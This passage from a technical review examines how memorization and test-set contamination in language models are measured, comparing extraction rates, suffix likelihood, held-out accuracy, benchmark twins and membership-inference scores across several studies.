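To include such cases, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) estimates the total probability of all continuations within five edits of the true suffix, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. There are too many such continuations to score individually. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even two replacements in a 50-token suffix allow more than a trillion versions. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since a reliable estimate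 of a probability near 0.1% requires about 100,000 samples per text.

Their solution is a form of beam search. At each step, the program extends each of the 20 most probable partial continuations with its 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. At the final step, it keeps all the complete continuations, up to 800. The researchers add up the probabilities of those within five edits of the true suffix. This sum is a lower bound on the total probability of such continuations, because the search may miss some. The search takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples.

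The search works because a 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% can include at most nine tokens that are not the model's top choice. Each such token has a probability of at most one half, so ten of them would bring the continuation's probability below 0.1%.

The researchers applied four rules to the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B:

| | Exact match only | Up to five edits |
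|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The highest rate is more than four times the lowest for the same model and passages. On 5,000 passages from after the model's training cutoff, the rates stayed close to zero. Later Wikipedia text can be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to memorization, as the problems with WikiMIA showed, but the near-zero rates suggest that the looser rules were not mostly picking up generic text.

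For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues found 1,606 passages that passed only when edits were allowed. In 1,289 of these, the exact suffix had zero probability because at least one true token fell outside the model's top 40. Some differences were trivial. In one passage, the only edit was a space after a dash, and the probability within the tolerance was 0.78.

Five edits can matter a lot in other texts, though. If a phone number in a form letter takes up four tokens, the rule would accept a continuation with the entire number wrong, so exact match is the better test for identifiers.

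### Settings that change the rate

Longer prefixes reveal more memorization. In the 2022 study, greedy decoding extracted 33% of sequences from a model with 6 billion parameters with 50-token prefixes, and 65% with 450-token prefixes. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the suffixes extractable from Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5% of the novel with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

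A longer prefix also gives the model more ordinary information, such as the characters' names, so some of the increase could come from better general prediction. But the researchers found no such effect on a novel published after training, where coverage of everything except the copyright notice stayed at zero at every prefix length.

Models can reproduce many memorized sequences from much less context. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) tested 20 models from six families with 32-token prefixes and suffixes. For sequences that Pythia and StarCoder reproduced exactly, half the prefix or less was often enough to get the same output.

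Text placed before the prefix can also change the result. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, scored suffixes from 50,000 web passages with and without another document in front of the prefix. Suffixes with probabilities well above the threshold almost always stayed above it. Those close to the threshold often crossed it, and more fell below than rose above. The extra document made less difference with longer prefixes.

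Satvaty and colleagues used a threshold of 16 for summed NLL, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 9 million. A passage can therefore count as extractable in their results even though the model would almost never generate it. Reporting the NLL itself avoids this problem, and it also avoids classifying a passage differently because of a small change in NLL near the threshold.

Suffix length matters because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. At 0.9 per token, a 50-token suffix has a probability of 0.5%, and a 100-token suffix 0.003%. To pass a fixed threshold of 0.1%, a 32-token suffix needs a typical probability of 81% per token, while a 100-token suffix needs 93%. A very short suffix can pass without being memorized. Rates from 32-token and 50-token tests are therefore not directly comparable.

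The probability of generating a suffix also depends on the decoding rule. Many systems let users set a temperature, T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose that at each position in suffixes A and B, the true token has only one rival. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of suffix A from 0.5% to 54% and that of suffix B from 27.5% to 40%, so A becomes the more likely of the two. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, and the probability of A approaches 1 while that of B approaches 0. Changing the temperature doesn't change what the model has stored, so suffix NLL under the model's unmodified probabilities is more suitable for measuring storage. The adjusted probabilities are better for predicting what users will see.

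The partial credit a continuation gets depends on how researchers align it with the true text. Chen and colleagues scored each continuation by the share of positions where its token matched the true one. Most scores were low, with a sharp spike at complete matches. However, one extra token at the start would shift everything after it, so an otherwise perfect continuation could score close to zero. Counting the edits needed to turn one text into the other avoids this problem.

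The choice of texts can affect the rate more than any of these settings. The rates of 33% and 65% come from a sample with many duplicated sequences. In a uniform sample from the same training data, the same model reproduced only about 7% of suffixes, even with 950 tokens of prefix. Chen and colleagues found that rates differed between model families by a factor of up to 100. StarCoder, which was trained on code, had the highest rate, at nearly 10%.

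### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

A very low suffix NLL can have different causes. The counting sequence, the Oscar Wilde quotation and the order reference from the first section could all have a suffix NLL near zero. In the taxonomy by Prashanth and colleagues, the counting sequence would be reconstruction because its pattern is predictable, the quotation would be recitation because it has many copies in the training data, and the order reference would be recollection because it has neither property.

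Prashanth and colleagues set the boundary for recitation at six copies after comparing the perplexity of sequences that Pythia 12B had and had not memorized. The difference was greatest for sequences with six copies and almost vanished for heavily duplicated ones, where perplexity was little help in telling which sequences the model could reproduce.

For reconstruction, the researchers checked only for repeating and incrementing patterns. Even the smallest models continued these almost as well as the largest, which fits the idea that the models had learned a rule. But text can follow many other patterns, and much of the code classed as recollection followed templates. The reported share of recollection therefore probably overstates how much rare and unpredictable text the model had memorized.

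The count of copies has a similar gap, because it includes only exact copies of a 32-token sequence. A Bible verse in an unusual translation can count as rare even though close variants are common. Prashanth and colleagues found that rare sequences with more close variants were no easier to reproduce, and in some tests were harder. They should have been easier if the variants explained the memorization. The researchers suggest that the model may learn the small differences between versions.

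Repetition and predictability also overlap. In the 2022 study, T5 models reproduced sequences with 138 to 158 copies more often than sequences with 159 to 196. Carlini and colleagues found that the group with fewer copies consisted mostly of blank space, so the number of copies alone could not explain the difference.

Repeated text can also make the test miss memorization, because the same opening may have several continuations in the training data. Among sequences with 100 copies, 15.8% of the outputs matched the expected suffix, but 32.6% occurred somewhere in the data. In the 16.8% that occurred in the data but did not match, the model had reproduced a different training text from the one under test.

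To tell the three causes apart, we therefore need evidence beyond the suffix NLL, such as a comparison with a reference model and a count of copies in the training data. Without that count, we may not know which document the model learned a long passage of prose from, even if it reproduces the passage exactly.

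## What does accuracy on seen examples measure?

Accuracy on seen examples is the share of questions from the training data that a model answers correctly. It includes both answers the model remembers and answers it can work out. To find out how much memory contributed, researchers also need the same model's accuracy on comparable questions that it never trained on.

### Splitting the test set

The cleanest method is to split a test set at random, add one part to the training data and keep the other part out. After training, researchers compare the model's accuracy on the two parts. Because the split is random, the parts should be about equally hard, so a difference larger than sampling error must come from training on one of them.

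In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues held out 10,000 questions from a mix of seven multiple-choice benchmarks and inserted others at random positions in the training data, between 4 and 144 times each. A model with 774 million parameters correctly answered 81.3% of the questions inserted 12 times, but only 49.2% of the held-out questions. The first score alone might make the model look more capable than it is.

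Test questions do not leak into training data at random. Braun notes that easy questions are shorter and more formulaic, and probably appear online more often. If someone searched a training set for test questions, then compared a model's accuracy on the ones they found with its accuracy on the rest, the model might do better on the first group only because those questions were easier.

The held-out questions also have to be unseen. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicates in all the common benchmarks. For example, one benchmark has two questions about how to close a cabinet, with the answers "push the door shut" and "shut the door". If one version is in the training data and the other is held out, training may raise accuracy on both, which shrinks the gap. After the researchers removed such pairs, a heavily contaminated model scored 42.2% on held-out questions and a clean model scored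 41.9%, so training on the seen questions had raised accuracy on the held-out ones very little.

### Memorizing an answer and exploiting it

A model can store the answer to a test question without getting a better score from it. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, measured the two separately. They trained BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in hidden words, on Wikipedia text mixed with sentences from film reviews. Each sentence came with a number for how positive it was. They then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further, on the task of rating sentences. They took one measurement before fine-tuning and one after:

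- memorization: accuracy on seen sentences minus accuracy on unseen ones when the model fills in a hidden rating, before fine-tuning
- exploitation: accuracy on seen sentences minus accuracy on unseen ones at the rating task, after fine-tuning

With 200 copies of the review data, memorization reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, memorization was 15 points and exploitation was below 1, so the model had stored some of the ratings without scoring any better as a result.

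Exploitation could also be higher than memorization, as it was when the review data came in the first third of training and exploitation reached 17 points. The fill-in test had evidently missed something that the fine-tuned model could use, so Magar and Schwartz treat its result as a lower bound on what the model has stored.

Whether a stored answer helps can also depend on the test's format. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned a small model on multiple-choice science questions that each ended with a letter, as in "Answer: A", then tested which option's text the model assigned the highest probability. Accuracy on the trained questions fell by 18 points, even though the training loss had dropped from 1.01 to 0.16. When they trained on the text of the correct option instead of its letter, accuracy on the trained questions rose by 49 points relative to untrained ones.

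### The ceiling

Memory can only raise a score on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong. Suppose a model solves a share u of the questions unaided and recalls the answers to a share r of the seen ones. If recall is independent of whether the model could have solved the question, then:

seen accuracy = r + (1 − r)u

gap = seen accuracy − u = r(1 − u)

With r fixed at one third, the gap depends heavily on how good the model is:

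| Unaided accuracy (u) | Seen accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 70% | 80.0% | 10.0 points |
| 95% | 96.7% | 1.7 points |

The model remembers the same share of answers, r, in every row, and dividing the gap by 1 − u recovers that share. In the experiment by Bordt and colleagues, the gap for questions with 144 copies was 54 points in the smallest model and 43 in the largest, but the formula gives similar recall for both, at 94% and 90%. The gap was smaller in the largest model mainly because its unaided accuracy was higher, at 52% against 42%. For questions with four copies, recall rises from 10% in the smallest model to 32% in the largest.

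These estimates are reliable only if the independence assumption holds. If easy questions recur most often online, a model will tend to recall answers it could have worked out anyway, and the formula will underestimate recall. If the model mostly recalls answers to questions it can't solve, the formula will overestimate recall. Without the assumption, a model with 70% unaided accuracy and a 10-point gap could have recalled the answers to anywhere from 10% to 80% of the seen questions.

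### Sampling error

Suppose a model gets 40 of 50 seen questions right (80%) and 665 of 950 unseen ones (70%). The gap is 10 points, and its standard error is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 950) = 0.058

The standard error of the gap is nearly 6 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.5 to 21.5 points. This includes zero, so the result is compatible with no memorization. Almost all of the error comes from the 50 seen questions, so testing more unseen ones would barely reduce it. Zhang and Emami put 50 questions from each benchmark into training, so their accuracy gaps also have large sampling errors.

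Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, multiply the standard error by 2.8 to estimate the smallest gap that a test has about an 80% chance of detecting. Here, that gap is 16 points.

Detecting recall takes many more questions when a strong model's accuracy is already near the ceiling. To detect recall of one third of the answers, a researcher needs about 290 questions in each half if the model's unaided accuracy is 70%, and about 2,250 in each half if it is 95%. GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, has only 1,319 test questions in total.

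The standard error also doesn't include differences between training runs. Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned each of four models four times on the same questions, changing only the random seed. For each model, the gain on those questions varied by 8 or 9 points between runs.

### Contaminating MATH

Memorization can easily raise scores on multiple-choice tests, because the model needs only a slight preference for the right option. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied tests where the model has to write out a solution, using MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test set. Because they held out no part of the test set, they compared each model with one trained on no copies.

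With up to 10 copies, accuracy stayed close to that of the clean models. At about 100 copies, it jumped to near its maximum. That is a very large number of copies, making up about 2% of the training data for the largest model and 20% for the smallest, by the paper's figures. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, although the copies were a smaller part of their data.

Test-set loss changed after far fewer copies than accuracy did. With a single copy, almost all the models had a lower loss than the estimated minimum for a clean model with unlimited computing power. That estimate extrapolates a fitted curve a long way, but the result is consistent with the idea that a model can store much of a solution before it can write out the whole thing.

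When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models' accuracy fell to almost zero, about the same as the clean models' accuracy. The contaminated models had therefore memorized particular solutions instead of learning to do the mathematics.

Temperature also had a large effect. Going from greedy decoding to a temperature of 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models with 10 copies or fewer. Scores fell more on long solutions, for the same reason that long suffixes are improbable. In the largest model with 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45% for solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% for those of 400 tokens.

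Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that raising the temperature could expose contamination. This might work, but their clean models could solve almost none of the problems, so we can't tell from the experiment how much genuine ability a stronger model would lose at the same temperature.

They also found an error in a widely used grading program, which marked about 30% of the benchmark's own reference solutions as wrong. A model that had memorized every solution would have scored about 70%. Limits on answer length can also lower scores. In a test by Opoku and Banahene, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71% on GSM8K problems when limited to 320 tokens. With 768 tokens and a grading program that recognized more answer formats, it scored 93%.

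### Forgetting

A model may see a test question many times in training and still end up no better at it than at questions it never saw. Bordt and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters on data that included 12 copies of some test questions. When they trained it on twice as much data as the Chinchilla guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter, its accuracy was 18 points higher on those questions than on unseen ones. At 15 times the guideline, they could no longer detect a difference.

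In another run, the researchers inserted all the copies between the first and second multiple of the guideline, then continued with clean text. After five more multiples, there was no gap in accuracy between seen and held-out questions, even for questions with 144 copies. It seems to matter that the later text was new, because when the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, the difference in loss between seen and held-out questions levelled off above zero.

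They found the same pattern in a larger model, OLMo 7B. Four copies of four benchmarks, inserted partway through training, raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) later trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about seven times the guideline amount and found a gap of about 1 point with 4 copies and 19 points with 144. The copies were spread over the whole run, and some came too late for the model to forget them, which may explain why the 19-point gap was still so large.

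Part of the explanation may be weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. What remains of an early update after many later steps is the product:

(1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γₙλ)

Here γ is the learning rate at each step and λ is the strength of the decay. Bordt and colleagues calculated that by the end of training, almost nothing remained of the updates from the first 40% of OLMo 7B's training, or from the first 10% of Llama 3 405B's. In their experiments, the models forgot faster than this product predicts. But the calculation is only a rough guide for large models, because an early update can affect everything the model learns afterwards.

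Studies disagree about when in training contamination has the largest effect. Bordt and colleagues found the smallest gaps for questions seen mostly early in training and the largest for those spread evenly throughout. Magar and Schwartz found the most exploitation when contamination came early, but they used a different kind of model, trained on at most 600 million tokens and then fine-tuned. The newer result, from Bordt and colleagues, is therefore probably the better guide to current models.

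Later training can also remove the advantage on seen examples. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems, the loss on the test problems fell for models that had been trained on fewer than 10 copies of them but rose for models trained on more. The heavily contaminated models were losing their stored solutions faster than they were learning to solve problems.

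These findings may not apply to private information, because Bordt and colleagues tested only benchmark questions. They warn that models might forget random strings at a different rate.

### Fresh twins of old benchmarks

Outsiders can't randomly split a test set that a developer has already trained on, but they can write new questions that resemble the old ones. The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned from human writers to resemble GSM8K (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). They matched the two sets on the estimated number of solution steps and the size of the answers. When they showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

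Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. The Phi and Mistral families showed a drop at almost every model size, while the strongest models of the time showed little or none.

A gap of this kind has two parts:

observed gap = r(1 − u) + (u − accuracy on the twin)

The second part is the difference in difficulty for this model. A twin that is 2 points harder produces a gap without any memorization, while one that is 2 points easier can hide a real effect. Zhang and colleagues had 14 people solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. The participants averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, so GSM1k, the new set, may be slightly easier. But if the published spread is the variation between people, the standard error of that difference is about 0.4 problems, so the test could have missed a modest difference in either direction. Still, a drop of 8 points is hard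 to explain by difficulty alone when other models showed no drop.

The small gaps of the strongest models are harder to interpret. A model with 95% unaided accuracy that recalled a third of GSM8K would have a gap of only 1.7 points. That is about two standard errors for test sets of this size, so the comparison would fail to detect it nearly half the time. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the view that strong models may have seen GSM8K but can also solve new problems.

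A large gap may not come from memorized questions either. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest gaps gave the text a fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems, or chosen the version that did best on GSM8K. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though their training data contained a few GSM8K problems and they gave the text a high probability.

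Rewording the old questions takes less work than writing new ones, but it can greatly change their difficulty. Xiao and Cheng found that clean models scored about 21 points higher on the original questions of HellaSwag, a benchmark about completing descriptions of everyday events, than on reworded ones. Deliberately contaminated models had about the same gap, so Xiao and Cheng subtracted the gap of a clean model. After this correction, models fine-tuned on test questions had an average gap of 18.7 points across benchmarks, and models fine-tuned only on the legitimate training questions had a gap near zero. The correction assumes that rewording affects both models equally, which is less likely if one is much more capable than the other.

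Comparing accuracy on original and reworded questions also misses memorization that doesn't depend on the exact words. Opoku and Banahene fine-tuned four models on a random 100 of 200 GSM8K questions. Relative to the other 100, accuracy rose by 25 points on the trained wording and by 19 points on unseen rewordings, so a comparison of the two wordings would have shown a gap of only 6 points. The models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained showed no such transfer, perhaps because they were too small to recognize a reworded problem. New problems with new answers, like those in GSM1k, avoid this weakness.

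Another kind of twin keeps the structure of each question and changes the names and numbers. GSM-Symbolic does this for GSM8K, and *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined the resulting drops in accuracy. Several were no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. One version of Gemma 7B scored 8.2 points lower on the variants, but the corrected p-value was 0.59, so the drop could easily be chance.

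Annual exams provide new questions without any extra work, although their difficulty may change from year to year. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) compared one model's results on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model scored 58.5% on problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on the 30 problems from 2025, which were released after its training data ended. The paper attributes the drop to harder problems, because the model finished its reasoning less often on the 2025 problems but correctly answered every one it finished. That is plausible, but a model that half remembers a solution may also finish sooner, so the finishing rate can't distinguish difficulty from memorization. The paper also reports that the model correctly answered 6.6% of the older problems it didn't finish and none of the unfinished 2025 problems, and interprets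 this difference as a trace of memory. With only 19 unfinished problems from 2025, a true rate of 6.6% would still give zero correct answers about a quarter of the time.

Twins also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first but promised to release it by June 2025, so newer models may have trained on it. Keeping a test private doesn't guarantee that models haven't seen it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that benchmark test sets have entered the training data of recent base models, and that there are early signs of models recalling hidden tests. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for a music task, it gave four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked but the instructions didn't mention.

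## Do the measures agree on the same models?

The perplexity gap, suffix likelihood and seen-example accuracy should all change when a model memorizes more, but they may not change together. Comparing them requires models trained on a known set of texts, which two projects have built. Memory Dial varies how hard training pushes a model to memorize, and Hubble varies how many copies of each text the model trains on.

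### One setting, three measures

Zhang and Emami trained groups of models that were identical except for one number, α (alpha), which runs from 0 to 1. It controls how much weight goes to a sharpened version of the usual loss:

loss = (1 − α) × NLL + α × NLL at temperature 0.1

At α = 0 this is ordinary training, which already causes some memorization, so α controls only the additional pressure. A temperature of 0.1 greatly exaggerates small leads. Suppose the true token has only one rival:

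| Probability of the true token | Ordinary NLL | NLL at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 4.07 |

The sharpened loss is close to zero once the true token has a narrow lead and large when it is narrowly behind, so it pushes hardest on tokens the model ranks wrongly. By the paper's own formula, the push on a true token with a probability of 0.6 is weaker than in ordinary training (0.17 against 0.4), although the paper describes a rich-get-richer effect on tokens the model already favours. Accuracy also depends mainly on which answer ranks first, so we might expect it to respond to α more than perplexity does.

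The experiment used six models, with 82 million to 27 billion parameters, and five question-answering benchmarks. From each benchmark, the researchers chose 50 questions at random, repeatedly mixed them and their answers into the training text, and held out the other 950. They trained each model at six values of α, with three random seeds per value.

Accuracy on the seen questions rose with α in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Going from α = 0 to α = 1 raised it by roughly 3 to 38 percentage points (slopes of 0.03 to 0.38). Accuracy on the unseen questions changed by at most 0.7 points, and since the split was random, a general improvement in the models can't explain the gains. The smallest slopes mean little individually, because 3 points is fewer than two questions out of 50, but 30 positive slopes would be very unlikely by chance.

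Some of the follow-up tests are harder to interpret. For GPT-2 Small on the science benchmark ARC-Easy at α = 0, one table gives an unseen accuracy of 46% and another gives 63%, with no explanation. In the table with the 63% figure, 11 of the 12 seen accuracies also can't be averages over 50 questions and three runs, because such an average must be a multiple of two-thirds of a percentage point. The researchers presumably used a different number of questions or runs there.

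In another test, accuracy on seen OpenBookQA questions rose from 59% to 67%, although the researchers had not injected any benchmark questions. The paper doesn't explain how the model had seen these questions, and it describes the training text for its smaller models as excluding benchmark data. If the model never trained on the questions, something other than memorization raised its score.

### A perplexity gap that shrinks

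Zhang and Emami also report the perplexity gap (unseen minus seen) for GPT-2 Small on SWAG, a benchmark that tests predictions of what happens next in everyday scenes. The gap fell from 5.70 at α = 0 to 0.58 at α = 1, and they interpret the smaller gap as stronger memorization. But memorization lowers perplexity on seen text, which by itself would widen the gap.

The paper's appendix gives losses for the same model on injected and held-out examples, and these do show a widening gap. The last column below converts them to perplexities, assuming that they are averages per token:

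| α | Gap reported on SWAG | Seen loss | Unseen loss | Gap implied by the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 5.70 | 2.41 | 2.58 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 4.86 | 2.31 | 2.58 | 3.1 |
| 0.4 | 4.02 | 2.12 | 2.57 | 4.7 |
| 0.6 | 3.40 | 1.99 | 2.56 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 3.43 | 1.89 | 2.56 | 6.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.58 | 1.74 | 2.56 | 7.2 |

So at α = 1, the model has its largest advantage on seen text according to the losses, and its smallest according to SWAG.

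Perplexity on unseen text fell too little to explain why the gap shrank from 5.70 to 0.58. A perplexity difference shrinks when both perplexities fall in proportion, but here both would have to fall about tenfold. Average NLL on unseen text would then drop by 2.3 per token, whereas the reported drop was 0.02.

The gap may also have shrunk because of a change in the scale of the raw scores that the model gives every token before computing probabilities. Suppose again that the true token has one rival, and that its probability is 0.9 on seen text and 0.7 on unseen text. The perplexities are then 1.11 and 1.43. If all the raw scores shrink to a tenth of their size, the ranking stays the same, but the perplexities become 1.80 and 1.92, and the gap falls from 0.32 to 0.12. Training at α = 1 might cause this, because the sharpened loss multiplies the raw scores by ten and the ordinary loss no longer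 keeps them at their usual size. The timing is consistent with this, since the gap was still 2.53 at α = 0.9 and dropped to 0.58 at α = 1.

Other results in the paper count against this explanation. Smaller raw scores would make the model less certain, so its loss on unseen text should rise and its sampled outputs should become more varied. Instead, loss on unseen text stayed at 2.56, and the average similarity between continuations of the same prompt rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 1 means that two continuations use the same set of tokens.

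It is also possible that the SWAG result has nothing to do with memorization. SWAG isn't one of the five benchmarks the researchers describe injecting, and the paper doesn't say whether they injected any of its questions. If they didn't, the gap is only between two sets of unseen questions, one of which may be harder.

The paper doesn't settle this because it gives only the difference between the two SWAG perplexities. Reporting each perplexity separately, with the temperature used to compute it, would show which of them changed. Until then, the losses are better evidence than the SWAG gap that α increases memorization.

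### Common words and suffix likelihood

Zhang and Emami used suffix NLL to ask whether models memorize frequent text more easily than rare text. They sorted sequences from the general training text by the average frequency of their tokens and split them into three equal groups. They then scored 16-token suffixes after 32-token prefixes, again with GPT-2 Small:

| Average token frequency | Suffix NLL at α = 0 | Suffix NLL at α = 0.8 | Fall |
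|---|---|---|---|
| High | 32.40 | 27.21 | 5.19 |
| Middle | 31.89 | 26.58 | 5.31 |
| Low | 36.76 | 29.69 | 7.07 |

The paper concludes that frequent sequences are easier to memorize, but it groups sequences by how often their tokens occur, not by how often the whole sequence occurs. A sentence made of common words may occur only once in the training data, and any competent model would still predict it better than a sentence full of rare names. The difference between the high-frequency and low-frequency groups could therefore exist without any memorization.

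The order of the groups doesn't fully support the conclusion either. The middle-frequency group had a lower NLL than the high-frequency group at both settings, by more than the variation between runs. If memorization is measured by the fall in NLL instead, the result reverses, because the low-frequency group's NLL fell the most, by 19% compared with 16% for the high-frequency group.

Even the fall in suffix NLL is hard to attribute to memorization, because the paper gives no suffix NLLs for similar text that the models had not trained on. Loss on held-out benchmark questions stayed steady, which suggests that α did not improve prediction in general, but web pages and books may behave differently. On sequences that occurred exactly once in the training data, suffix NLL fell from 3.42 at α = 0 to 2.94 at α = 0.6, but the paper again gives no figures for unseen text. These values appear to be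 averages per token, while those in the table look like sums over 16 tokens, so they are not directly comparable.

### Inserting texts at random

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) varied the training data instead of the loss. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For half of the models, they added passages, biographies, chats and test questions to this text. They inserted each item 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random, with fewer levels for small datasets. To keep these counts accurate, they first removed web documents that matched the items and dropped short test questions that already occurred in the web text.

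This design provides two baselines. Texts with 0 copies show how a model scores comparable material that it did not train on. The standard models, which trained without the insertions, show how predictable each text is without that training. Both are needed, because the models with insertions gave a higher likelihood than the standard models even to biographies with 0 copies, having learned the template that all the biographies shared. Comparing only the two kinds of model would have counted this as memorization.

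The measures mostly agree on what increases memorization. On nearly all the tests, memorization grew more slowly with the number of copies when the training set was five times larger. The larger models also memorized text after fewer copies. In a separate comparison of models with about the same number of parameters, those with more layers memorized slightly more.

The measures also agree on the effect of timing. When the researchers inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model showed no memorization of them. It showed more memorization of texts inserted in the last quarter than of texts inserted throughout the run. During training, both the likelihood of Wikipedia passages and the model's preference for the exact wording of inserted sentences rose while the insertions continued and declined afterwards.

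### Four copies or sixteen

The measures detect memorization at different numbers of copies. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, loss on Wikipedia passages was significantly better than the baseline at 4 copies, but exact matching showed no difference until 16.

The exact-match test gave the model 50 tokens and required it to reproduce the next 100 without a mistake. Suppose the true token has a 95% chance of ranking first at each position, independently of the other positions. The chance that it ranks first at all 100 is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. If the chance at each position is 99%, the chance for all 100 is 37%. A model can therefore get much better at predicting a passage while its exact-match rate barely changes, after which further small improvements raise the rate quickly.

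Loss, in contrast, falls with every small increase in a token's probability, and averaging over many passages makes a slight shift detectable. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) describes extraction as a test of whether the model can reproduce a sequence, and loss as a test of whether any trace of it remains. The two results for Wikipedia passages are compatible. After 4 copies, the model had retained something from the group, but there is no evidence that it could write out the passages.

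The researchers expected popular books to be easier to memorize than obscure ones, because other web pages are more likely to discuss or quote them. Loss and generation gave similar results, with no noticeable difference between popular and obscure books in the 1-billion-parameter models and only a slight advantage for popular books in the 8-billion-parameter ones.

### Membership scores by number of copies

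Wei and colleagues also tested how well loss identifies individual texts as part of the training data. The table gives AUCs for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures in brackets are for the standard model, which was trained on none of these texts, so they show how far the groups differed by chance.

| Copies | Passages from obscure books | Biographies | MMLU test questions |
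|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 (0.52) | 0.54 (0.49) | 0.53 (0.51) |
| 4 | 0.56 (0.49) | 0.65 (0.50) | 0.63 (0.50) |
| 16 | 0.73 (0.50) | 0.90 (0.52) | 0.86 (0.51) |
| 64 | 1.00 (0.54) | 1.00 (0.49) | 1.00 (0.46) |
| 256 | 1.00 (0.55) | 1.00 (0.52) | 1.00 (0.48) |

A single copy in the training data gives almost no signal. For book passages, more than half of the small advantage over guessing also appears in the model that never trained on them. At 64 copies, the larger model's loss separates members from non-members almost perfectly. The smaller model needs more copies. Its AUC for book passages was only 0.73 at 64 copies and came close to 1 only at 256.

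The AUC depends on the kind of text as well as the number of copies. At 16 copies, it is 0.90 for biographies but 0.73 for book passages. This may be because the biographies all follow one template and so differ less in difficulty, which makes a given drop in loss easier to detect. Each biography also contains a long random identifier, and memorizing it can lower the loss a lot.

Min-K%++ was generally the most effective attack, but its results on the most heavily copied texts were odd. For book passages, its AUC fell from 0.987 at 64 copies to 0.949 at 256, while that of plain loss reached 1. The researchers found this surprising and did not explain it, but the formula may be the reason. If there are only two possible tokens, a true token with a probability p above one half scores √((1 − p) / p), which is 0.33 when p is 0.9 and only 0.03 when p is 0.999. A true token with a probability of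 0.001 scores −32. As a model becomes more certain, its correct predictions score closer to zero and its rare confident mistakes score further below zero. A few such mistakes could give a well-memorized passage the same score as an unseen one.

### Membership scores and extraction

A high membership score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can reproduce a text. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared membership scores with extraction for individual canaries, which are artificial secrets planted in training data. The AUC for predicting which canaries were extractable was 0.69 for a score based on loss and 0.54 for a membership score called WBC. In a separate test, WBC had distinguished members from non-members with an AUC above 0.96 on several models, although those models had different training settings.

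Membership inference compares texts in the training data with texts outside it, while predicting extraction requires comparing the training texts with one another. If training leaves a clear trace of almost every canary, the membership scores will nearly all be high and will be of little use for predicting which canaries the model can write out in full.

*Leak It* (2026) found that specific records can leak even when the average membership score is near that of a baseline that never queries the model. Extraction was concentrated in a small share of records, and these barely affected the overall distribution. The paper recommends that privacy audits report extraction for each document, including the worst cases.

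Two measures can rank models in opposite orders. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) compared models trained on DNA sequences. DNABERT-2 had the largest perplexity gap, between 1.51 and 1.61, but its training sequences were hard to extract. SimpleDNALM had almost no gap, but it reproduced many of the sequences repeated most often in training.

The paper concludes that memorization is not a single phenomenon, but the measures may disagree partly for simpler reasons. DNABERT-2, like other BERT models, is trained to fill in hidden tokens, so it may be bad at generating continuations regardless of what it has memorized. For SimpleDNALM, strong recall of a few repeated sequences could have little effect on an average over many texts.

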